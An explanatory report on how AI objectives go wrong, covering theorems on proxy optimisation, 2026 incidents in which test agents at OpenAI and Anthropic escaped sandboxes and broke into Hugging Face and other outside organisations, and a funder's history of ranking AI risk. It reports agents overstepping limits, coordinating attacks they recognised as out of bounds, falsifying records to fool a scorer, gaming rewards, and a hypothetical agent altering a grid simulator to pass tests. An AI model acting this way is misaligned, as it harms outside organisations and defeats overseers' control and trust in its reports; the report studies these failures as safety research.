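The intended objective and the programmed one may also agree until someone optimises the programmed one. Amodei and colleagues imagined a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The designer's data were accurate, but they came from a robot that had no reason to waste bleach. Once bleach use is rewarded, the robot can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

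A small error can also grow over time. The 2ε bound applies to whole courses of action, and an error of ε at every step can add up to 100ε over 100 steps. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a project that takes 100 steps, but the program also mistakenly gives it 5 points for every step it spends holding the project's budget. The error is small compared with the 100-point reward, but that reward averages only 1 point per step, while an agent that keeps the budget and never starts work averages 5.

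*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind for rewards that give slight credit for a means to the goal. In its main example, an agent that stays at the intermediate stage earns, on average, a twentieth of the reward for reaching the final goal, but it still does better by staying because reaching the goal commits it to a very long time elsewhere.

### Objectives that leave something out

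An objective can also be accurate about everything it mentions but omit something people value. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the objective assigns the vase no value. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but there may be too many other fragile things to list. The researchers warned that an agent with such an objective might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

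Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this concern into a theorem. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The world consists of several quantities, and people would like more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point one quantity can rise only if another falls. Each quantity also has a lowest possible level.
- The objective mentions only some of the quantities and rewards increases in them.
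- The system keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it without limit.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the system could get a higher score by reducing that quantity a little and using the freed resources to increase something the objective does mention.

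Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. They leave out variety, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

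Suppose the four levels start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total value of 18. As the system raises the first two, revenue and engagement, at the expense of the others, it might reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for the best possible total of 20. But it will keep going, because revenue and engagement can still rise. If no level can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The programmed score has risen throughout, from 6 to 10 to 14.1, so anyone who watched only that score would have seen steady improvement.

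Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the system eventually pushes total value below any level you name, whichever incomplete objective it has. The first is mathematical compactness, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any standard you set. The second is that some quantity missing from the objective can fall far enough. They also prove that without compactness, this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

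An example from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows the role of the second condition. People value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, but the objective contains only happiness, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If beauty can't fall below 0, the system stops with happiness at about 4.25, and the total value of happiness and beauty is the same. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to about 4.32, while the total drops to about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, the total is about −95.7. The system gives up a lot of beauty for almost no extra happiness because the objective leaves beauty out.

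Neth uses the same example against the theorem. With a floor of 0 for beauty, people who start with 3 of each see their total fall from 6 to 4.25. But people who start with 2 of each see it rise from 4 to 4.25, because the floor limits their loss even when the system destroys all the beauty it can. He also objects that compactness rules out any set of values on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective could plainly do harm in those cases too.

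He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when something missing from the objective is currently above its minimum, and any world in which it reached its minimum would be worse than today's. Combined with the first theorem, this condition implies that pursuing the objective to the end leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Unlike compactness, it allows for a limit to how bad things can get, but it doesn't establish how much worse off people end up.

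Whether a floor is reassuring depends on how bad it is and whether the system has the power to push anything down to it. The number of living people can't fall below zero, for example, but reaching that floor would mean extinction.

### Catastrophe from competence

Ariane 5's guidance computers did harm by shutting down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe the opposite case, a system that does harm because it is extremely good at pursuing its objective. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which score only outcomes, so a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Objectives that score the actions themselves, such as imitating people, avoid this kind of problem but give up much of the benefit.

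They define catastrophe using two levels of performance. The first, "contemporary value", is the best an agent can do if it knows nothing about the world or what its designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. This level is called "contemporary" because things stay roughly as they were before anyone switched the robot on. The second, "primordial value", is the best average result from an extremely capable agent pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with what people want. Such an agent would rearrange the world to suit its goal, probably leaving little that people value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between these two levels.

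The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps running the grid as it does now. Random changes are unlikely to do much harm, because getting engineers to accept even one change to the code takes considerable skill.

Now suppose the company rewards the agent for reducing the number of outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A very capable agent could reduce them by loosening the limits. It could then alter the simulator so its code still passed the tests. The company would see fewer outages and good test results while the risk of a catastrophic blackout increased. Marklund and colleagues compare this to reports of coding agents that change software tests to get better results.

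A less capable agent might have fixed ordinary bugs instead and made the grid more reliable, because it wouldn't have found the other way to earn its reward. This is the same effect as adding action C to the haulage firm's options.

Engineers could protect the limits and the simulator once they knew about this problem. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can prevent any particular failure they have identified. Their argument is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and they try to show this by calculating how much information a safe objective would have to contain. In simplified notation, the result is

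*I* ≥ *D* / *p*, where *D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*q*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*)).

The symbols mean the following:

- *I* is the number of bits of information about the designer's wishes that the objective must contain.
- *t* is the safety threshold.
- *q* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, a measure of how well things go when a capable agent pursues an unrelated goal.
- *p* is how likely a capable agent would be to succeed if it tried to bring about one particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments and taking the easiest outcome.

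*D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Dividing by *p* matters because the outcome the designer describes may prove impossible, so the objective has to identify many acceptable alternatives.

If *t* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of outcomes. But *D* reaches terabytes only if *q* is around one divided by a number with trillions of digits. Such a small *q* is conceivable, since almost every random arrangement of that much data would be meaningless, but nobody has measured *q* or *p* for a real system.

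The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so a system that learns a blackout in Leeds is bad learns nothing about a blackout in York. People's values are much more regular, and a reward model is useful because it generalises to new cases. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the system would still need a prohibitive amount of information, at least if actions have predictable results and outcomes in the same group are equally attainable. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Their result would not apply if a modest amount of data could teach a system which outcomes are acceptable across very different situations.

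### Undoing what people have built

A second paper by the same group, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), defines catastrophe differently. It compares the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent with "orthogonal value", the value of a simple sequence of events unconnected to what people want. The drop from the first to the second represents the loss of everything that past and future human effort contributes. The paper measures how catastrophic a result is by the fraction of that drop it causes, which is tiny for a broken vase.

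In one example, an agent moves around a 48-by-48 grid in which people want to be near one square and far from another. The value without the agent is about 7.8, because people have already moved close to the first square and continue to approach it. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that brought the value down to 3.9 would have caused half the drop from 7.8 to 0.

They also describe a person who has spent a long time building a city in the video game Minecraft. Filling the game world with random blocks would destroy the city, but the result would still be much better than the worst possible world. For a player with a spider phobia, the worst world might be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders, which random blocks would almost never form.

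If an AI system's objective leaves something out, people could lose everything they have built, but the system is much less likely to produce what they hate most than one whose objective has a reversed sign.

### Systems that don't maximise

In all these models, the system pursues its objective as far as it can, which real systems don't do. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of AI safety research, objected that maximising expected utility is not a good model of what AI systems will do by default.

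If a system settles for an action scored within δ of the highest, the proof of the 2ε bound still limits the loss to 2ε + δ. Settling for a lower score can also protect people when the condition fails. Suppose the haulage system, with C wrongly scored at 12, checks its three options in random order and takes the first with a score above 9. It picks C only one time in three, but it would pick C every time if its operators raised the threshold to 10.

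Marklund and colleagues prove something similar in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent balances its expected score against a KL penalty for departing from its default behaviour, much like the penalty that kept GPT-2's text fluent. They show that, however little information the objective contains about what people want, some choice of objective and penalty strength lets the agent do better than contemporary value. The result requires only that some of the possible default behaviours are better than others. It doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny.

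There is experimental evidence that optimising too hard can do harm. Neth cites work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who found similar behaviour when they trained systems against a simplified reward model. But the decline would not necessarily continue to the point of catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their rewards have been benign.

They also note that developers often stop training early and then deploy the model without further learning. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximise anything while people use it, but it might still behave as if it did. The group calls for research into when such models are safe.

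### Changing the objective during use

People can also change an objective when they see it going wrong. Amodei and colleagues thought this was usually enough for the simple systems of 2016. If an advertising system kept promoting the same few adverts because they were already popular, its operators would notice and replace it after losing some revenue. They were more worried about agents that act over longer periods or directly control things such as industrial machinery, because people might be unable to oversee or correct them in time.

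Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model so that people can turn the system off or give it a new objective at fixed intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might trade a huge amount of one thing for a tiny gain in another before anyone can react. The safest choice is then to turn it off immediately.

The result improves if the system doesn't waste resources. People can then have it work on what matters most now and change its goals as their priorities shift. As long as the system changes the world slowly enough between interventions, outcomes are guaranteed to improve until the most important quantities matter equally. Power Peg, the abandoned function that ruined Knight Capital, shows why speed matters, since it made millions of trades before staff understood what was wrong.

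Neth doubts that people could carry out this plan, because they would have to know how much each quantity matters in every new situation. If they knew that, they would have little need for a simplified objective. He suggests the more modest approach of letting the system run until things start to get worse, then stopping it and trying a better objective. He admits that people may not recognise a decline if its effects are delayed or something else could have caused it. The company running the electricity grid would have this problem, because its measurements would keep improving until the blackout.

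Both plans require a system that lets people intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say so explicitly, but their model takes it for granted.

### Limiting what the system affects

The danger in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would disappear if the system could leave everything missing from its objective exactly as it was, because every gain in the programmed score would then be a real gain. They also prove that combining this restriction with the right sequence of new objectives would eventually lead to the best possible state.

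"Exactly as it was" is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalised for any change in its surroundings would try to stop other people from changing them too. One could instead compare the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

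They also considered capping the reward so that an agent gains nothing from extreme strategies. This helps only if ordinary good behaviour can reach the cap. If the haulage firm capped all scores at 10, the dangerous schedule would still beat the other two, which score 9.2 and 9.4.

A simpler limit is to prevent the system from taking the dangerous action. The reversed sign caused a loss of only 1.5 when the haulage system had just A and B to choose from. In the electricity grid example, the company could block the agent from editing safety limits or the simulator and let it work on everything else. The limit has to hold even when the agent would score higher by getting around it. Whether it would hold is a computer security question that none of these theorems covers.

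### From a bad choice to a disaster

The theorems also provide little information about timing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove what happens eventually, but their model doesn't specify when. Neth stresses that a result about the long run can't establish how quickly things go wrong without further assumptions about how the system changes the world. Whether the decline takes ten years or ten minutes could determine whether a developer can correct it.

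The theorems also don't give a probability that anyone will build a system that meets their assumptions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue that research on specification errors in general can establish that a particular kind of failure exists, but can't by itself establish how likely extinction is. They add that an argument for extinction has to explain why people living in many different places and circumstances could neither stop the harm nor adapt to it.

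In the grid example, the model explains why an agent might choose to loosen the safety limits. The number of people harmed by the resulting blackout would depend on whether hospitals had generator fuel, whether neighbouring grids stayed up, and how quickly engineers could restore the old settings.

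## Faulty tests in 2026 that let AI agents reach real systems

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got out of a closed network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, in this case because nobody had noticed that the test machines were connected to the internet.

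### Impossible tasks and a shared package store

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a hidden piece of data. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block such work. For safety, it relied on a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

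In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identifies two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be unusually persistent. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model. They also found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use one specified weakness and said that any other method would count as a failure.

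Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness could not lead to a break-in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of their targets. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that no model had ever solved, and found 198 of 898, or 22%. Both figures can be right if models solved some of the impossible tasks by a forbidden route. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

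People had also made a mistake in isolating the agents. OpenAI gave them an internal store for the software packages they needed, but many agents shared one login, and the store didn't keep its users apart. A stuck agent could see traces of the others and leave notes for them, and the notes grew into a message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed. Agents first left such notes in May, during training, and around 26 May an OpenAI team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the store. The next day investigators found that somebody had taken administrator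 control of it, so OpenAI shut it down, withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the weaknesses it had found. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with a fresh copy of the store, before the leaders responsible for security incidents understood what the message board meant.

By the end of 8 July, agents had built another message board and were back on the internet. They reached the internet, and then got into Hugging Face, by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details and a rented machine that other people had left exposed. The machine belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that the customer had left it open to anyone and that Modal's own systems were not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

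### A check that did not exist

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. A few agents organised the work and handed out assignments. Others ran experiments because the results might help the other agents, even though this would probably ruin their own attempt at the test.

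Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held it back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated immediately without attacking anyone else. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the 'second program'. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked, while OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score.

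These models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read why agents joined the attack. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. One agent wrote that the plan was malicious and did not take part.

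Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed to limit it to seven questions.

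### Nine days before OpenAI knew

The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to 13 July. The company caught it with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort real alarms from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that had carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. The day after publication, OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

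OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It did so because agents had meanwhile taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network, which set off an alarm on 19 July. While looking into the alarm, investigators found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored on another company's service.

By then the attack was long over, and OpenAI's staff had not knowingly ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 of the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified were gone by early that morning. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym tests once its investigation was under way, and on 25 July it stopped all use and training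 of the research model.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process datasets at Hugging Face, copied four private code repositories and obtained some of the company's passwords and internal data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its passwords, and it reported the intrusion to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

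### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which reached real organisations. All six used test environments run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

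Each exercise asked the model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag, and set no limits on where to look.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of a real company's database | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
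| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's stolen passwords | Considered that it might be on the real internet, and decided that it was not |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In the first case, the test's designers had given their fictional company a name that matched a real website. In the second, Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then treated the year on the system clock, 2026, as evidence that the scenario was staged, and did not revisit that conclusion. The package stayed online for about an hour before the public software library automatically removed it.

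The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it on 24 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The human error was very small, in that two companies were each wrong about whether a network was closed, and nobody tested it.

### Configuration failures or the agents' own choices

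Anthropic at first leaned towards the more comforting explanation, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. A good deal supports this explanation. The models didn't have to escape from anything, and they had been given false information about where they were. The fixes are also ordinary. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to check the network before every test, confirm that each task is solvable, and write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

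OpenAI has some similar evidence. After the incident, it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and controls that its customers' agents get. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. On this view, people removed the usual safeguards for a test, made mistakes in the test, and then corrected them.

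But the open connection only gave the agents an extra option, like the third schedule in the haulage example, and an agent still had to find that option and take it. If Anthropic had left an ordinary program in the same sandbox, no outsider would have noticed. Schneier asks how the Hugging Face attack differs from the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988 after its author lost control of it. One difference is that the worm followed instructions a person had written, whereas OpenAI's agents chose to go after Hugging Face without being told to, because it might hold something useful.

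The failed repair in early July is the best evidence for this second reading. After OpenAI closed one route out of its sandbox, agents found a different one about a day after the tests restarted, whereas Knight Capital's Power Peg kept doing exactly what it had done before when staff tried the wrong fix. OpenAI had erased the old message board, so these agents had no notes from it. But the research model had been in training while earlier boards existed, and its agents quickly built a new one.

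On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. In this case, the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. It still described a failure of operational security, but added two failures in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interpreted new evidence in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI likewise described its agents' actions as misaligned with the tasks it had given them.

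Configuration errors explain how each incident started and most of what Mythos 5 and the internal research model did in Anthropic's tests. They don't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, and they explain even less of what happened at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents wrote down that they were out of bounds and kept going. Both companies traced the agents' choices partly to earlier human mistakes in training.

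### Training that rewarded cheating

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on large numbers of practice tasks, each with a program that scores the result. If a task is broken, a model may be able to score well only by cheating, and training then makes it more likely to cheat again.

OpenAI found examples when it reviewed its records. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, although the page offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did serious cases of agents passing each other data they were not supposed to share. OpenAI says it tries to fix broken tasks, but that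 at its scale it can't easily ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

Anthropic has confirmed several errors of its own:

- In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling up caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty.
- Some training runs had scored the model's written reasoning by accident. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this, because it could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. The company traced the fault to several misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time.
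- In April it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults that included broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat.
- Staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about a faulty environment as false alarms, which kept it in training longer.

To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations, some based on the Hugging Face attack, in which another language model played the outside world. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a scoring program. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, nor did several models Anthropic has released.

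This resembles what Wang and colleagues found when they rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers in one subject and it became misaligned in others. Anthropic's environments are more realistic, since they came from its own production training and nobody had designed them to be harmful. But the experiment exaggerates the problem because it collected 80 faulty environments in one place. Anthropic also doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the July incidents.

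The accidental scoring of written reasoning was an implementation error, in the terms used for OpenAI's reversed sign. Most of the tasks that a model could cheat on were specification errors, since the scoring programs worked as written. The damage came from the number of these very small mistakes, and from a model that carried the habit of cheating into situations where the targets were real.

### The pauses that followed

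Both companies paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to the statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that a significant number of other jobs had to wait until the company moved them to better-protected systems. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and paused its higher-risk practice environments for several weeks. Some were still off at the end of August, awaiting human review.

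OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that if staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the work automatically. The system resembles the Andon cord that Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019, but a person doesn't have to trigger it. An automatic pause would have made a difference on 27 June, when the alarm worked but the people who received it let the run continue.

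Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that tighter security will be enough as agents become more capable. The July repair supports their doubt, since OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and agents found others. Removing impossible tasks and rewards for cheating may help more than tighter security, because an agent that can succeed honestly has less reason to look for a way out.

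### Why the harm stayed limited

None of these events came close to a global catastrophe. The CrowdStrike update, which involved no AI agent, disrupted far more organisations. Nobody has reported an injury from the 2026 incidents, and Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion within days.

The agents' goals largely explain why they didn't do more harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was mapping out what it could do, with some caution. An agent seeking a high score on a hacking test has no reason to damage the company it has broken into. Someone with the same access and worse intentions might have tried to alter models that thousands of people download.

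The agents also remained easy to switch off, because they ran on computers their developers controlled and ending a run ended the agent. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere. OpenAI's agents did try to hide things, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them small trials. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not the staff. When Hugging Face cut them off, some agents assumed the service had broken down and wrote that they would wait for it to come back.

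These limits came from the agents' goals and circumstances more than from anyone's precautions, and the sudden end of so many runs on 12 July may have been luck. Writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Whether that is right depends partly on what the agents would have done if a better score had required more serious harm. That question fell outside the scope OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on.

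## How one funder ranked AI against asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics

Between 2014 and 2016, Open Philanthropy moved AI from third place on a shortlist of catastrophic risks to the top of its priorities, and it published its reasons at each stage. The organisation began as GiveWell Labs, a part of GiveWell, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

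Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, made the first comparison. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, judged each risk by three criteria:

- Importance is how likely the disaster is and how much harm it would do.
- Crowdedness is how much money and attention other people already give it.
- Tractability is how much difference a donor could make.

He thought catastrophic risks did well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. Governments and insurers give them little attention, partly because many of the people who would benefit haven't been born and can't demand action. But nobody has much practice at preventing disasters that have never happened, and a donor might never find out whether a grant helped.

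### Natural and human-made risks

Berger concluded that human-made risks were a greater threat than natural ones. His general argument was that *Homo sapiens* has already survived natural risks for several hundred thousand years. If natural disasters had a 10% chance of wiping out the species in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years (30 such periods) would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Since people are still here, the natural risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years.

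A 10% chance per 10,000 years is about 0.1% per century, which is already small, but the argument doesn't show how much smaller the true figure is. At 1% per 10,000 years, the species would survive 300,000 years 74% of the time, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. The argument also covers only extinction, and an eruption could starve much of humanity without ending it. Berger also mentioned the problem of anthropic bias. Only a species that has survived can look back at its record, so it will find that it survived however dangerous its past was.

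Human-made risks have no such record. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology were only decades old, and Berger thought some of the most dangerous technologies might not exist yet.

The figures for particular natural hazards supported the same conclusion. A US National Research Council report put the chance of an asteroid impact that might cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000 per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had found 93% of the asteroids that large, and none of those was going to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. Counting only the other 7% lowered the chance to about 1 in 100,000 per century. Impacts like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs are rarer, at 1 in 100 million per year, and NASA had found every asteroid of that size.

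Volcanoes looked like a bigger risk than asteroids. Estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, but Berger thought eruptions big enough to cause major crop failures happened at most once every 10,000 years. That gives a chance of less than 1% per century, which could still be hundreds of times the asteroid risk.

| Risk | Likelihood or severity, as Berger saw it | What decided its place |
|---|---|---|
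| Asteroids | About 1 in 100,000 over the next century | Very unlikely, and NASA was already tracking them |
| Large eruptions | Less than 1 in 100 over the next century | Nobody could predict them reliably or prevent them |
| Antibiotic resistance | A growing health problem, but people lived without antibiotics until about 1940 | Unlikely to threaten civilisation |
| Geomagnetic storms | Anything from regional power cuts to years of global blackout | Experts disagreed about the harm |
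| Nuclear weapons | Among the most extreme | Donors already spent tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Flu pandemics now, engineered diseases later | First choice |
| Solar geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Possible conflict between countries, or a badly needed emergency measure | Second choice |
| AI | Possibly extreme, but very uncertain | Third choice |

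Berger guessed that his top three risks each had perhaps a 1% or greater chance of causing extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, though he called this very difficult to quantify. He put the expected deaths from natural catastrophes at perhaps hundreds or thousands a year, averaged over the long gaps between them. A 1% chance per century of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people would average 800,000 deaths a year. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to a World Health Organization figure cited in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). If the chance is 0.001% instead of 1%, the average falls to 800 deaths a year, which is within Berger's range for natural catastrophes.

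### Why AI came third

Biosecurity, which covers pandemics and biological weapons, came first because it combined an existing threat with a more speculative one. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation working on it. He thought a new donor might influence how the government spent its much larger sum. Geoengineering research had about $10 million a year worldwide, and scientists told him they would do more if they had the money.

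Berger was less sure about AI, which his colleagues had only begun to investigate. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. Many thought AI-enabled crime and accidents in crucial systems were worth preparing for, but he didn't count these as global catastrophes. AI stayed on the shortlist partly because he had found no rigorous public assessment in which credible researchers explained why they were not worried. He thought it might be worth paying for one, even if it showed that they were right not to worry.

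Karnofsky disagreed in a note he added to Berger's text, saying he found AI more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that expert opinion was a reason to doubt whether early work would help, but thought the stakes justified it even if the chance of success was fairly low. He also suspected that researchers had not looked into the problem, and so had no good reason for their confidence. He and Berger had the same evidence but disagreed about what the experts' lack of interest meant and how far enormous stakes can make up for a small chance of success.

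### The 2015 investigation

The evidence about expert opinion changed first. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI risk, and many prominent researchers signed an open letter that followed. Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update", because relevant experts now said that preparatory research was worth doing. It still ranked biosecurity first but added that AI might be the greater threat. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research, and it was unclear how much a second donor could add.

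GiveWell's report on AI later that year gave the full argument. It based much of its case for worrying about loss of control on a comparison with evolution. Humans came to dominate other species, probably because they were more intelligent, and they evolved from their nearest ancestors quickly by evolutionary standards. A fairly small advantage in intelligence may therefore bring a very large advantage in power. The comparison is suggestive, but it is a single case, and chimpanzees did not design humans or test them beforehand, as people can with AI.

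The report also gave misuse more weight than most organisations then working on AI risk did. Governments might use AI for surveillance, or to plan and run military operations. If one country expected a rival to get such a system, nuclear deterrence could become less stable before anyone had built it. Dario Amodei, then an adviser, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

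An AI that learned from experience and ran much faster than a human brain might also change too quickly for trial and error to work.

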